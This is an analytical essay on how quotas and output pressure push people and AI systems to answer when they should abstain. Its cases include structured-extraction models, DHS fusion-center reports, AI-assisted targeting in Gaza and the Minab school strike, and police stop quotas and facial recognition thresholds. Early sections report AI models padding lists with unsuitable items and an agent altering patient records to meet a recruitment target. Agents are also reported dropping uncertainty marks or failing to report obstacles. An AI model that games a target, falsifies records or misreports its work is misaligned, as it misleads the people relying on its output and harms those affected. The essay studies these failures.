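A police office might use a language model to turn written burglary reports into database records, each with a required "suspect" field that accepts only names from a list of known local offenders. If 60 out of 100 reports contain evidence against someone on the list, even a model that reads all 60 correctly must put a name in the other 40 records. As a result, 40% of the records name a suspect against whom the report contains no evidence.

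The office then adds "no suspect identified" to the list. Suppose the model chooses it for 36 of the 40 reports without evidence and, by mistake, for six of the other 60. It now names 58 suspects, four of them (about 7%) without evidence. Of the 42 names it no longer gives, only six were useful. If the model ignores the new option, it still gives all 100 names, so the office has to test the new form on reports that it knows contain no suspect.

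The rule for filling gaps can make the compulsory version worse. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, tells models to use the first entry in a required field's fixed list when they can't find the value and the form has no default. If the list were an alphabetical list of offenders, a model following that rule would name the first person on it as the suspect in all 40 burglaries.

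Leaving the field blank would avoid this but would be ambiguous. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes a field the model explicitly marks as empty from one missing from its output. In the police database, a field marked as empty would mean that the model found no suspect, while a missing field might mean that it never processed that part of the report. An officer would need to reread the report only if the field were missing.

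### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given a deployed model a stream of cases, varied how many it had to answer per hour or day, and measured how often it abstained or flagged a case. Barali and Paudel came closest. They varied the minimum number of entries a model had to list and recorded whether it padded the list or noted that it was short, but the minimum applied within one document rather than across a stream of cases.

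Their results show that many open models will fill a list with unsuitable items to reach a set number. They suggest, but do not show, that a daily quota would make a model name suspects when it would otherwise abstain. A model that receives one photograph at a time may have no information about the day's total, in which case a quota could affect it only through the people who set it up.

The studies of agents also show that some models break rules when they can't meet a target honestly. Changing a patient's record is different from giving a doubtful answer, so a model that never does the first may still do the second. Usman's results are the strongest evidence that an operator can eliminate a model's abstentions after training, but they concern required formats, not quotas.

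A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give an agent the same cases with and without a quota, show it a running total, let it abstain or flag at any point, and repeat the test with a time limit.

### Whether following the quota is correct behaviour

Arguably, a model that answers every case when instructed to is doing its job. The operator may know things the model doesn't, such as that an examiner will check every name and that even a weak lead is worth ten minutes of work. Under Chow's rule, the threshold for answering is also low when errors do little harm. A model that overrode the instruction would be relying on its own judgement of when to abstain, which can be poor, as the experiment with "Unknown" shows.

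Barali and Paudel accept that the padding they found is partly instruction following. They still count it as a failure because their prompts also asked for all the requests in the email, and a sign-off is not a request. A developer writes a schema once, before seeing any documents, so its minimum is weak evidence of what the user wants from a particular document. When the prompt said that fewer items were fine, seven of the eight models gave shorter lists than when they were given only the minimum. An operator can therefore often resolve the ambiguity by adding one sentence that says whether shorter lists are acceptable.

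The reply is even weaker for the clinical trial, because the agent's instructions required it to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria. By altering the records, it violated that requirement to satisfy another part of the job. Developers try to settle some of these conflicts in advance with written rules for model behaviour.

Answering every case seems acceptable when the people who receive the answers can tell which ones are guesses. One compromise is for the model to answer every case and mark the weak answers. The operator still gets the full number, and an examiner can start with the unmarked answers or check the marked ones more closely. The marks also record which answers were weak, information a quota would otherwise erase, so the operator can drop those answers later without running the model again.

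However, models under pressure may drop the marks first, as they did in SciIntegrity-Bench. GPT-6.2's failure to report obstacles suggests that newer models have a related weakness. Even when agents in SciIntegrity-Bench listed limitations, they often put them in a separate section and left the unsupported findings unchanged. A mark is safer in a required field next to the name, so that readers always receive both together.

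Labelling an answer "weak" also doesn't justify giving it when there is no evidence for it. If a burglary report doesn't describe anyone, any name in the "suspect" field is an accusation picked from a list, and the label would still overstate the evidence against that person.

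## Report quotas and target production in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have imposed quotas on the people who write their reports, and in 2012 a US Senate investigation counted how many of those reports were unusable. The Israeli and US armed forces have since used AI to help produce military targets, and a wrong recommendation can get people killed. Nobody appears to have tested a daily quota on an AI system.

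### The fusion center quota

A *fusion center* is an office in which US federal, state and local agencies share information about threats. There were 72 in 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security stationed its own intelligence officers in many of them. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined these officers' reports in *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012).

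A report usually began with something an officer had learned from the local police. If the officer thought federal agencies should know about it, he or she sent a draft to the department's headquarters. Staff there checked whether the draft was useful and complied with privacy and civil liberties rules, then either published it to other agencies or cancelled it. The department could therefore abstain at two points, when an officer decided whether to write a draft and when headquarters decided whether to publish it.

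Production pressure made it harder not to write a report. The department managed contractors by a daily quota, and one former officer told the subcommittee, "If you wanted to stay employed, you produced reports." One draft described two men in a bass boat behaving oddly on a lake at the Mexican border. A reviewer at headquarters concluded that sitting in a boat where people don't normally fish was not worth reporting.

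Headquarters cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts that the subcommittee examined, or 31%. Officials said that staff appraisals did not include how many of a person's drafts headquarters had cancelled, so an officer had little to lose by filing a useless one. In the formula for the answering threshold, B/(A + B), B is what the officer gains by staying silent when a report would be useless. If a useless draft counts toward the quota and its cancellation has no consequences for the officer, both B and the threshold are zero.

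Four officials wrote 108 of the 188 cancelled drafts. This suggests the quota was not the only cause, since pressure alone would probably have produced bad drafts more evenly across the staff. It also means that counting cancellations in appraisals would have identified most of the problem quickly.

Only 17% of published reports had any recorded use, though the true share could be higher because readers may have used others without recording it.

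The department tried to fix the quality problem by adding reviewers, including lawyers and staff from its privacy and civil liberties offices. Drafts then waited months, sometimes nearly a year, and many went out of date. Suppose officers file 50 drafts a month and reviewers can handle 40. After ten months, 100 drafts are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half months, whether or not it is useful. Extra review can catch bad reports, but the queue will shrink only if officers file fewer drafts or the department hires more reviewers.

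Scrutiny can also make an office too reluctant to report. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the department's intelligence office had identified specific threats related to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but published nothing about them until 8 January. One collector submitted a report for review on 5 January, but the office did not distribute it until 8 January. Staff who collected information from public sources described hesitancy to report after criticism of their reporting on civil unrest the previous summer. The inspector general also blamed inexperience and poor training.

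### The department's reply

The department rejected the Senate report as out of date and misleading. Its spokesman says in Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012) that the investigators relied on limited data from two to three years earlier and refused to review relevant intelligence. He adds that the department had found and corrected many of the problems before the investigation began.

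Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate committee, also disagreed with the subcommittee. He said the centers had helped generate hundreds of tips and leads for current FBI investigations, and he faulted the investigators for not reviewing finished reports that analysts in Washington had written from the centers' raw information. Eight police and government associations objected that an investigation focused on terrorism would undervalue the centers' work on ordinary crime.

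These replies mostly defend the value of the centers. None of the replies quoted in Government Executive disputes the quota or the number of cancelled drafts. Thomas O'Reilly, a former Justice Department official, pointed out that the centers had helped produce some 25,000 "fully vetted" reports of suspicious activity in a year. This figure also measures output, although vetting should have removed some of the worst reports.

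The count of cancelled drafts is strong evidence because it comes from the department's own records. The evidence that the quota caused them is weaker. It rests largely on interviews, and nobody compared the drafts with those of similar officers who had no quota. No AI system was involved, and both the officers and headquarters could have abstained. Headquarters often did, but only after people had spent time drafting and reviewing reports that should not have been written.

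### Pressure for current reporting

Analysts can feel pressure to publish even without a numerical quota. In *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), the anthropologist Rob Johnston found from hundreds of interviews that the demand for daily reports on current events crowded out longer research. One analyst recalled having 60% of the working week for long-term projects about 15 years earlier, compared with 20% to 25% at the time of the interview. An analyst can meet a daily deadline with an accurate but shallow item, but problems emerge later when nobody has had time to check an old assumption.

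The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reported in 2005, examined why US agencies had wrongly concluded before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It criticized the president's daily briefings for repeating questionable evidence under attention-grabbing headlines, which made the case look stronger than it was. It also found that the agencies had not made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions.

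The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, so demand for frequent reports can lower quality even if nobody asks for a particular answer. Johnston relied mainly on unnamed interviewees, while the commission could question officials and examine classified documents. Neither measured how many errors analysts would have avoided with more time. The analysts and their editors could have abstained by leaving a weak item out of the day's briefing, but they would still have had to fill the briefing.

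### Target generation in Gaza

A military organisation may count its output in targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Israeli outlet Local Call, describes the Israeli army's use of an AI system to generate more potential targets than ever before. A former intelligence officer compared the process to a factory. The officer said staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

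Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day. His figures support the claim that output rose sharply, but the claim about how the army judged its staff depends on the anonymous testimony.

*Lavender* (2024), a later investigation by the same magazine, drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a different system, which scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known members of armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person the system selected. The main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings.

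At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 180 people an hour. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that a voice or name belongs to a woman, but not to weigh the evidence that a man is a fighter. The sources said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the system's selections were wrong. They also said the system had selected as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If that error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were selected by mistake.

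One officer said the total changed constantly because it depended on where staff set the threshold for counting someone as a fighter. This is the threshold in Chow's rule, and lowering it adds the targets with the weakest evidence. The sources also said superiors pressed them for more targets when the list ran short.

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It responded to the 2023 investigation by saying it followed international law and attacked military targets, not civilians. In 2024 it denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

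The military may partly be describing its rules while the officers describe what happened in practice, because an army can require an independent examination that its staff then complete in 20 seconds. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long the reviews took and how often analysts rejected a name. If the officers' account is accurate, the system abstained on anyone who scored below a threshold, and it would have abstained more often if a commander had raised that threshold. The reviewers could also reject a name, but they had little time to find a reason.

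### Maven's throughput

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the military uses it to get from raw data to a strike.

1. The software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar and other data into one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
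2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each.
3. A person checks the labels and selects a target.
4. The software ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it, taking account of time, distance and fuel.
5. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, have summarized documents and answered questions within Maven. With the system's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people work in parallel and planners had prepared some targets years earlier.

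The best-known measure of Maven's productivity comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, partly because people still validate the AI's labels. But it gives no error rate for either team, so the comparison supports only the claim about speed.

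The defenders have a plausible argument. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, estimated that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 72 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent on collection, the same person would have more than 20 hours. With Maven, the people who set the pace of a campaign can choose whether to use the extra time to examine each target more closely or to approve many more targets.

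Sources disagree about how many of the Iranian targets an AI system proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more limited role. Its sources, mostly unnamed former officials and people familiar with the campaign, say the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and relies on lists people have compiled over decades for fixed sites such as bases. The distinction matters because the campaign's worst known error involved a fixed site.

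### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. Counts vary, and Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165 dead, including pupils, teachers and parents.

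The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school also had an online presence for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the military's records on foreign sites, still listed the building as part of the base.

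Preliminary findings reached the press within two weeks. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the military's inquiry, reported that officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from this outdated record. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed through more than a dozen anonymous sources that the inquiry pointed to a US strike and a probable intelligence error. The missile fragments are separate evidence that the United States fired, since it was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawk missiles.

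The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says that at least one analyst noticed the building had changed and recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

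That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported long-standing problems with it in 2020. The analyst's flag was a note attached to a copy of the record that the people choosing targets never saw.

### The bypassed warnings

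The target-development software did produce warnings. In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes after bypassing alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these alerts as repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's software, to reverify the old intelligence.

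*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's follow-up for CNN, cites two sources who said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources also said that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, this is a clear example of production pressure, because acting on the warnings would have delayed the target list.

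CNN's three sources on this point are all anonymous, and no public document confirms what they said. The New Arab and Common Dreams also carried the story but relied on the same three people, so their articles do not corroborate it. The sources seem to have had access to inside information. A US official who replied to CNN's follow-up acknowledged failures at several levels over many years but did not say whether commanders had bypassed the alerts.

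Alert fatigue, which also occurs in hospitals, could be part of the explanation. Suppose 1% of the sites on a target list change use each year. After seven years, reportedly the age of the imagery for the Minab site, about 68 of every 1,000 sites would have changed. A commander who dismissed an age warning on all 1,000 would be right about 93% of the time, but would also approve about 68 strikes on sites whose use no longer matched the record.

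If checking an old record took an hour, a team of 20 would need 50 hours, or about two days of continuous work, to check 1,000 of them. That delay can be dangerous at the start of a war, when an enemy may move its missile launchers or fire them, but it matters much less for a building, which will be in the same place two days later. An office that cannot check everything could therefore strike the recently verified and mobile targets first, and leave old fixed sites until someone has looked at a new photograph.

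### People or AI

Critics blamed AI soon after the strike, but Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. They described the base as a fixed target that US staff had probably selected long before the war. Human reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they saw something odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab.

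Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than a team of people. A web search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have found the school. Some targeting experts likewise hope software will compare each target with public maps and refer any mismatch to a person. This is a reasonable case for automated checks, but a check helps only if someone acts on the result. According to CNN, the military already had automatic warnings about the age of its data.

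Just Security raises a different concern, that if Maven or a similar tool took in the old classification without verifying it, the software may have given the mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence" even though it did not create it. Officials have said AI is unlikely to have caused the error. Even so, a faster system can make an old record more harmful because people have less time to question it.

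Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Maven project in its early years, is the most prominent critic to speak under his own name. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work. Shanahan had no reported part in the strike, so he can offer expertise on the system but no firsthand knowledge of the decision. His account suggests that the military greatly sped up targeting after letting its supply of trained checkers shrink.

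### Official findings since March

The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account. It announced an independent investigation in March 2026 and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. According to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April. In July, two dozen Democratic senators complained that Congress had still not seen it. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports further demands for its release.

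Cohen's sources also said that by early July nobody had ordered the military's usual in-depth review of all the relevant intelligence. This review is the third stage of the damage assessment that analysts normally complete after a notable strike. In the first two stages, they determine whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. One source linked the missing review to events in 2025, when a similar review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

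A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years. Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

In September 2026, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* reported that US officials had known within hours that their own military was responsible, citing officials involved in the investigation. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in the matter, so its report is a weak substitute for the document itself.

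Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The investigators interviewed people involved in the strike, and their answers could have helped other officers avoid a similar mistake while the war continued. But Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted this material to a handful of its officers.

### Who could have held back the strike

The law of war requires attackers to abstain when doubt remains about a target. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If they doubt the status of a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, they must presume that it is civilian. An officer working from a seven-year-old photograph therefore has a legal reason to check the target again, even when commanders demand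 more targets.

US procedure gave several people the chance to catch the outdated classification. Staff at the Defense Intelligence Agency could have corrected the record. Central Command's targeting officers were supposed to confirm the building's current status instead of accepting the database entry, and military lawyers reviewed targets at each level of command. But a lawyer who saw only the old classification would have had no reason to object. Just Security concludes from this that the whole system was more at fault than any one person.

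The commanders had the clearest opportunity. They could have ordered *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used this procedure. If CNN's sources are right, commanders could also see the alerts and had the authority to wait.

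That would also be relevant to their legal responsibility. Just Security considers a war crimes case against commanders unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. An alert that a record is old is less specific than a warning that a building is a school. A more realistic charge, according to the article, is dereliction of duty, a military offence that covers negligence and does not require intent to hit civilians.

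Three missiles hit the school, and there may have been a last chance to stop the attack after the first. The principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and the second missile struck that room. Investigators have to establish whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles or whether the military had programmed all three in advance. If all three were programmed in advance, nobody could have abstained once the attack had begun.

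The software flagged old data but could not block targets, and by CNN's account the process let commanders continue without new evidence. A mandatory check would have kept every target with an expired record off the list until an analyst confirmed it from a recent image. Commanders would probably want to override the check in an emergency, but if they could override it for the whole list at once, it would protect no better than the alerts. Requiring a separate override and written reason for each target would slow commanders most when the list contained the most old records.

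## Activity targets and facial recognition thresholds in policing

Police forces often judge officers by how many stops, tickets or arrests they record. An officer who decides a suspicion is too weak to justify a stop is abstaining, but under an activity target that decision can look like idleness. Records made to meet a target may later become data for software that predicts crime. A force that wants more leads can lower the match threshold on its facial recognition software. In 2024 British police chiefs raised such a threshold because of bias, then reversed the increase a month later when forces complained about losing leads.

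### Stops and tickets

New York's stop-and-frisk programme is the best-documented case. Officers recorded 4.4 million street stops between January 2004 and June 2012 and took no further action after 88% of them. They frisked people for weapons in about half the stops and found one in 1.5% of those frisks. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge ruled that the city had violated the constitution. She found that senior officers had pressed for more stops without due regard for whether the stops were lawful.

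The records got worse as the number of stops rose. Officers filled in a form for each stop, and the share of forms that named no specific suspected crime went from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009.

The city replied that it set performance goals, not quotas, and that managers need to know whether officers are working. The judge relied on officers' testimony, secret recordings of station meetings and survey research. That evidence establishes that officers were under pressure, but not how many of the stops would have happened without it.

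In 2012, John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the criminologist Eli Silverman surveyed retired officers of all ranks and received nearly 2,000 replies. About 35% of those who had retired since 2002 reported high pressure to write stop reports, compared with about 19% of those who had retired between 1995 and 2001. About half of the recent retirees personally knew of manipulated crime reports, typically ones that made an offence look less serious. Officers therefore felt pressure to record more stops and fewer serious crimes. The respondents chose to reply and were recalling events from years earlier, so the percentages may not represent the whole force.

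Journalists revealed in 2022 that four Connecticut state troopers had created hundreds of fake tickets, apparently to look more productive. Auditors from the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project then compared the tickets in the state's traffic-stop database with those in the court system. They concluded in 2023 that at least 25,966 records from 2014 to 2021 were probably false, and possibly as many as 58,553.

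Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor appointed by the governor to conduct a later inquiry, reported in 2024 that the great majority of the troopers under suspicion had not deliberately falsified anything. She attributed most of the mismatches to careless data entry and technical faults, and identified seven officers for further investigation. Comparing two databases can reveal a ticket that never reached a court, but not whether the trooper lied or made a typing error. In either case, a program trained on the traffic-stop database would learn from an incorrect record.

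### From police records to predictions

Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will be involved. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, but officers are under pressure to record more activity and patrol the first twice as heavily. They record 100 offences there and 50 in the second. Software trained on these records would rate the first district twice as dangerous and send more patrols there, and those patrols would record more offences.

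*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing software and had also faced government investigations or court orders over unlawful or biased policing. It found that in nine of them, data from the period of misconduct could have reached the software. The evidence was largely circumstantial because police and suppliers rarely disclosed what data the systems used.

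Later research has shown that leaving out stops and arrests does not solve the problem. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a system for Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. It still misjudged which districts had the most crime, because victims in some districts report a smaller share of crimes. The news organisation The Markup examined 23,631 predictions made in 2018 for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than half a percent matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The predictions were poor, but this does not show that activity targets had distorted the data.

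Some evidence also goes against the fear of biased arrests. A randomized trial in Los Angeles, published by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler in 2018, found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and patrols guided by analysts. But both groups used the same police department's records, so the trial could not detect bias that the records introduced in both. No published study appears to have traced records made under a quota through to the output of a deployed system.

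### Making officers write down a reason

New York also provides evidence that a small procedural change can make officers abstain more. In March 2013 the police department ordered officers to justify each stop in a written narrative, where previously they could mostly tick boxes. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), Mummolo compared stops just before and just after the order took effect. Crime and the city's population change little from one day to the next, so a sudden shift in stops on that date probably came from the order.

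The number of stops fell abruptly, and the share that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose, as one would expect if officers dropped their weakest stops first. For example, if 100 stops produce five weapons, and officers drop the 50 least promising, which would have produced one, the success rate rises from 5% to 8%. Extra paperwork acts as a penalty on each stop, so it raises the officer's threshold for making one.

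The design provides stronger evidence about the immediate effect than about the lasting one. The city recorded 532,911 stops in 2012 and 191,851 in 2013, but the number had already begun to fall, and the *Floyd* trial opened less than two weeks after the order. Officers may also have continued to make some weak stops without recording them, which would have raised the recorded success rate without changing their behaviour. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that officers found as many weapons as before; in the example, they found one fewer.

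### How a face search works

British police use *retrospective* facial recognition to identify someone in a photograph after a crime. The search has six steps.

1. An officer submits a *probe*, the photograph of the unknown person, which may come from a security camera, phone or doorbell.
2. The program finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers. If it can't extract the features it needs, it returns nothing.
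3. It compares the probe with every *reference* photograph on file and calculates a similarity score for each pair.
4. If the force has set a threshold, the program discards every reference that scores below it.
5. It ranks the remaining references and returns the highest-scoring ones, up to a set maximum, as a *candidate list*.
6. A trained operator decides whether anyone on the list is the person in the probe, and passes any match to an investigator, who is supposed to look for other evidence.

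A program with no threshold returns candidates for every usable probe photo. If the person is not on file, every candidate is wrong. The FBI's face search worked much like this when congressional auditors described it in 2016, returning between two and 50 candidates. A threshold lets the program abstain by returning an empty list.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how the threshold affects the results of the Cognitec software that British police use. The laboratory searched about 180,000 reference photographs 3,513 times for people who were on file and 3,914 times for people who were not.

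| Threshold | Person on file: correct match returned | Person not on file: someone returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

On these photographs, a threshold of 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and lost few of the correct ones. The chance that a match is right also depends on what share of the people police search for are on file, so a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance. At a threshold of 0.80, about 97% of the non-empty lists would contain the right person if half of the people searched for were on file, but only about 66% would if 5% were.

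The test probably overstates the system's accuracy. Most of its photographs were sharp and well posed, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test's, so an unrelated face has far more chances to score highly. If each reference photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would grow to about 19% with 19 million references. The true increase is probably smaller, since false matches tend to involve particular kinds of face.

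### Poor and altered probes

Police sometimes keep searching after facial recognition returns an empty or useless candidate list. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019), Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school describes a 2017 case in New York in which a camera recorded a man stealing beer from a pharmacy. The picture was heavily pixelated, and a search returned no useful match. A detective thought the man resembled the actor Woody Harrelson, so staff searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They picked a man from the new candidate list, and police arrested him.

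Garvie also found that New York police edited probe photos before searching. They replaced an open mouth with a closed one, pasted in open eyes from other people's photographs, and filled in the hidden half of a face by mirroring the visible half. Such edits can help the program find a face and raise its scores, but the added features may not match the suspect's. A threshold offers little protection against false matches here, because the program scores an edited photo the same way as an unedited one.

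Rules vary on which images police may submit to a facial recognition search. Washington State bars police from searching with a sketch, and from substantially manipulating a picture in ways the software's supplier did not intend. Other rules restrict what police do with the result. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone.

In Britain, some police forces still run searches with images other than photographs of the suspect. Staffordshire Police told Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, that it had used composite images, a modern version of the police sketch. An academic who helped develop the composite system said its recognition rates were "very poor". In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, found that some users had uploaded blurred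 images or images showing several faces. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes those findings from the Guardian's coverage.

Poor photographs on file can also limit matches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a joint review by two Scottish watchdogs found a "sizeable portion" of the custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for facial recognition searches. A Scottish force with a match target would do better to retake its custody photographs properly than to lower its threshold.

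### The British threshold reversal

The UK's Police National Database contains more than 19 million custody photographs. Police forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found the search software biased. It was more likely to suggest wrong matches when the photo being searched showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under.

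The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. According to council documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of little use, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

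At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. No published document mentions a quota for leads, but the forces' complaint had the same effect on the threshold as a quota would have. The figure in the council's documents counted every list with at least one candidate, whether or not the right person was on it.

The public did not learn of the bias until December 2025, when the government published the laboratory's report. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the ICO, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

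### How large the bias was

At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory's searches for people who were not on file returned a false match for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Black women had the highest rate, at 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for White women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, no group had any false matches.

Raising the threshold reduced false matches for everyone, but the laboratory noted that it also increased the relative imbalance between groups, as long as some false matches remained. The absolute rate matters more to someone at risk of a wrongful arrest. A group with false matches in one of every 1,000 searches is better off than a group with false matches in one of every ten, even if the first group's rate is ten times that of its comparison group and the second's is only twice.

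A high threshold also affects correct matches unequally. At 0.90, the program returned the right person for 99.0% of Asian men and 83.0% of Black men. Police using that threshold would therefore have missed Black suspects more often than Asian suspects, making crimes involving Black suspects harder to solve.

A false match harms someone other than the person in the probe image. The laboratory points out that people whose photographs are already on file may become suspects. Wilding reports that British forces have kept photographs of people they released without charge, although a judge ruled the practice unlawful in 2012.

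### How many of the lost leads were correct

The council's documents give the number of lists before and after the change, but not how many contained the right person. The table shows two possibilities for every 1,000 searches. The totals of 560 and 140 come from the documents, and the other figures are invented to fit them.

| | Mostly wrong leads lost | Mostly correct leads lost |
|---|---|---|
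| Lists before the change | 560 | 560 |
| Of these, lists with the right person | 150 | 500 |
| Lists after the change | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, lists with the right person | 140 | 140 |
| Correct leads lost | 10 | 360 |

If the left-hand column is roughly accurate, the forces gave up a large reduction in false matches to recover a handful of real ones. They had good reason to complain if the right-hand column is more accurate, because the higher threshold would have missed hundreds of identifiable suspects.

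The laboratory's results support the left-hand column, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven in every 100 correct matches. But a blurred camera frame can score poorly even against a photograph of the same person, so the loss on real probes was probably greater. The laboratory says that forces may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The complaints don't show which column is right, because a force that values leads would notice getting fewer of them whether or not the lost ones were correct.

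The police could have tested the effect of the change by running a sample of earlier searches at both thresholds. They could then have checked which of the candidates excluded by the new threshold operators had confirmed, and which of those confirmed matches later investigation had supported. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold now in use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test does say that, at the setting police use, the program returns the correct match in over 99% of searches for people on file. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range where the false matches and the bias appear.

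### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that it took the findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm, and that trained officers carefully review every result before anyone acts on it. The *Summary* adds that police treat results as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for corroboration. After the bias finding, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind users of these checks.

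A low threshold is defensible if the checks on candidates work, since a false candidate then does little harm, while a missed match could leave a violent offender free. But candidates are listed because they look like the suspect, which makes a wrong one harder for the operator to catch.

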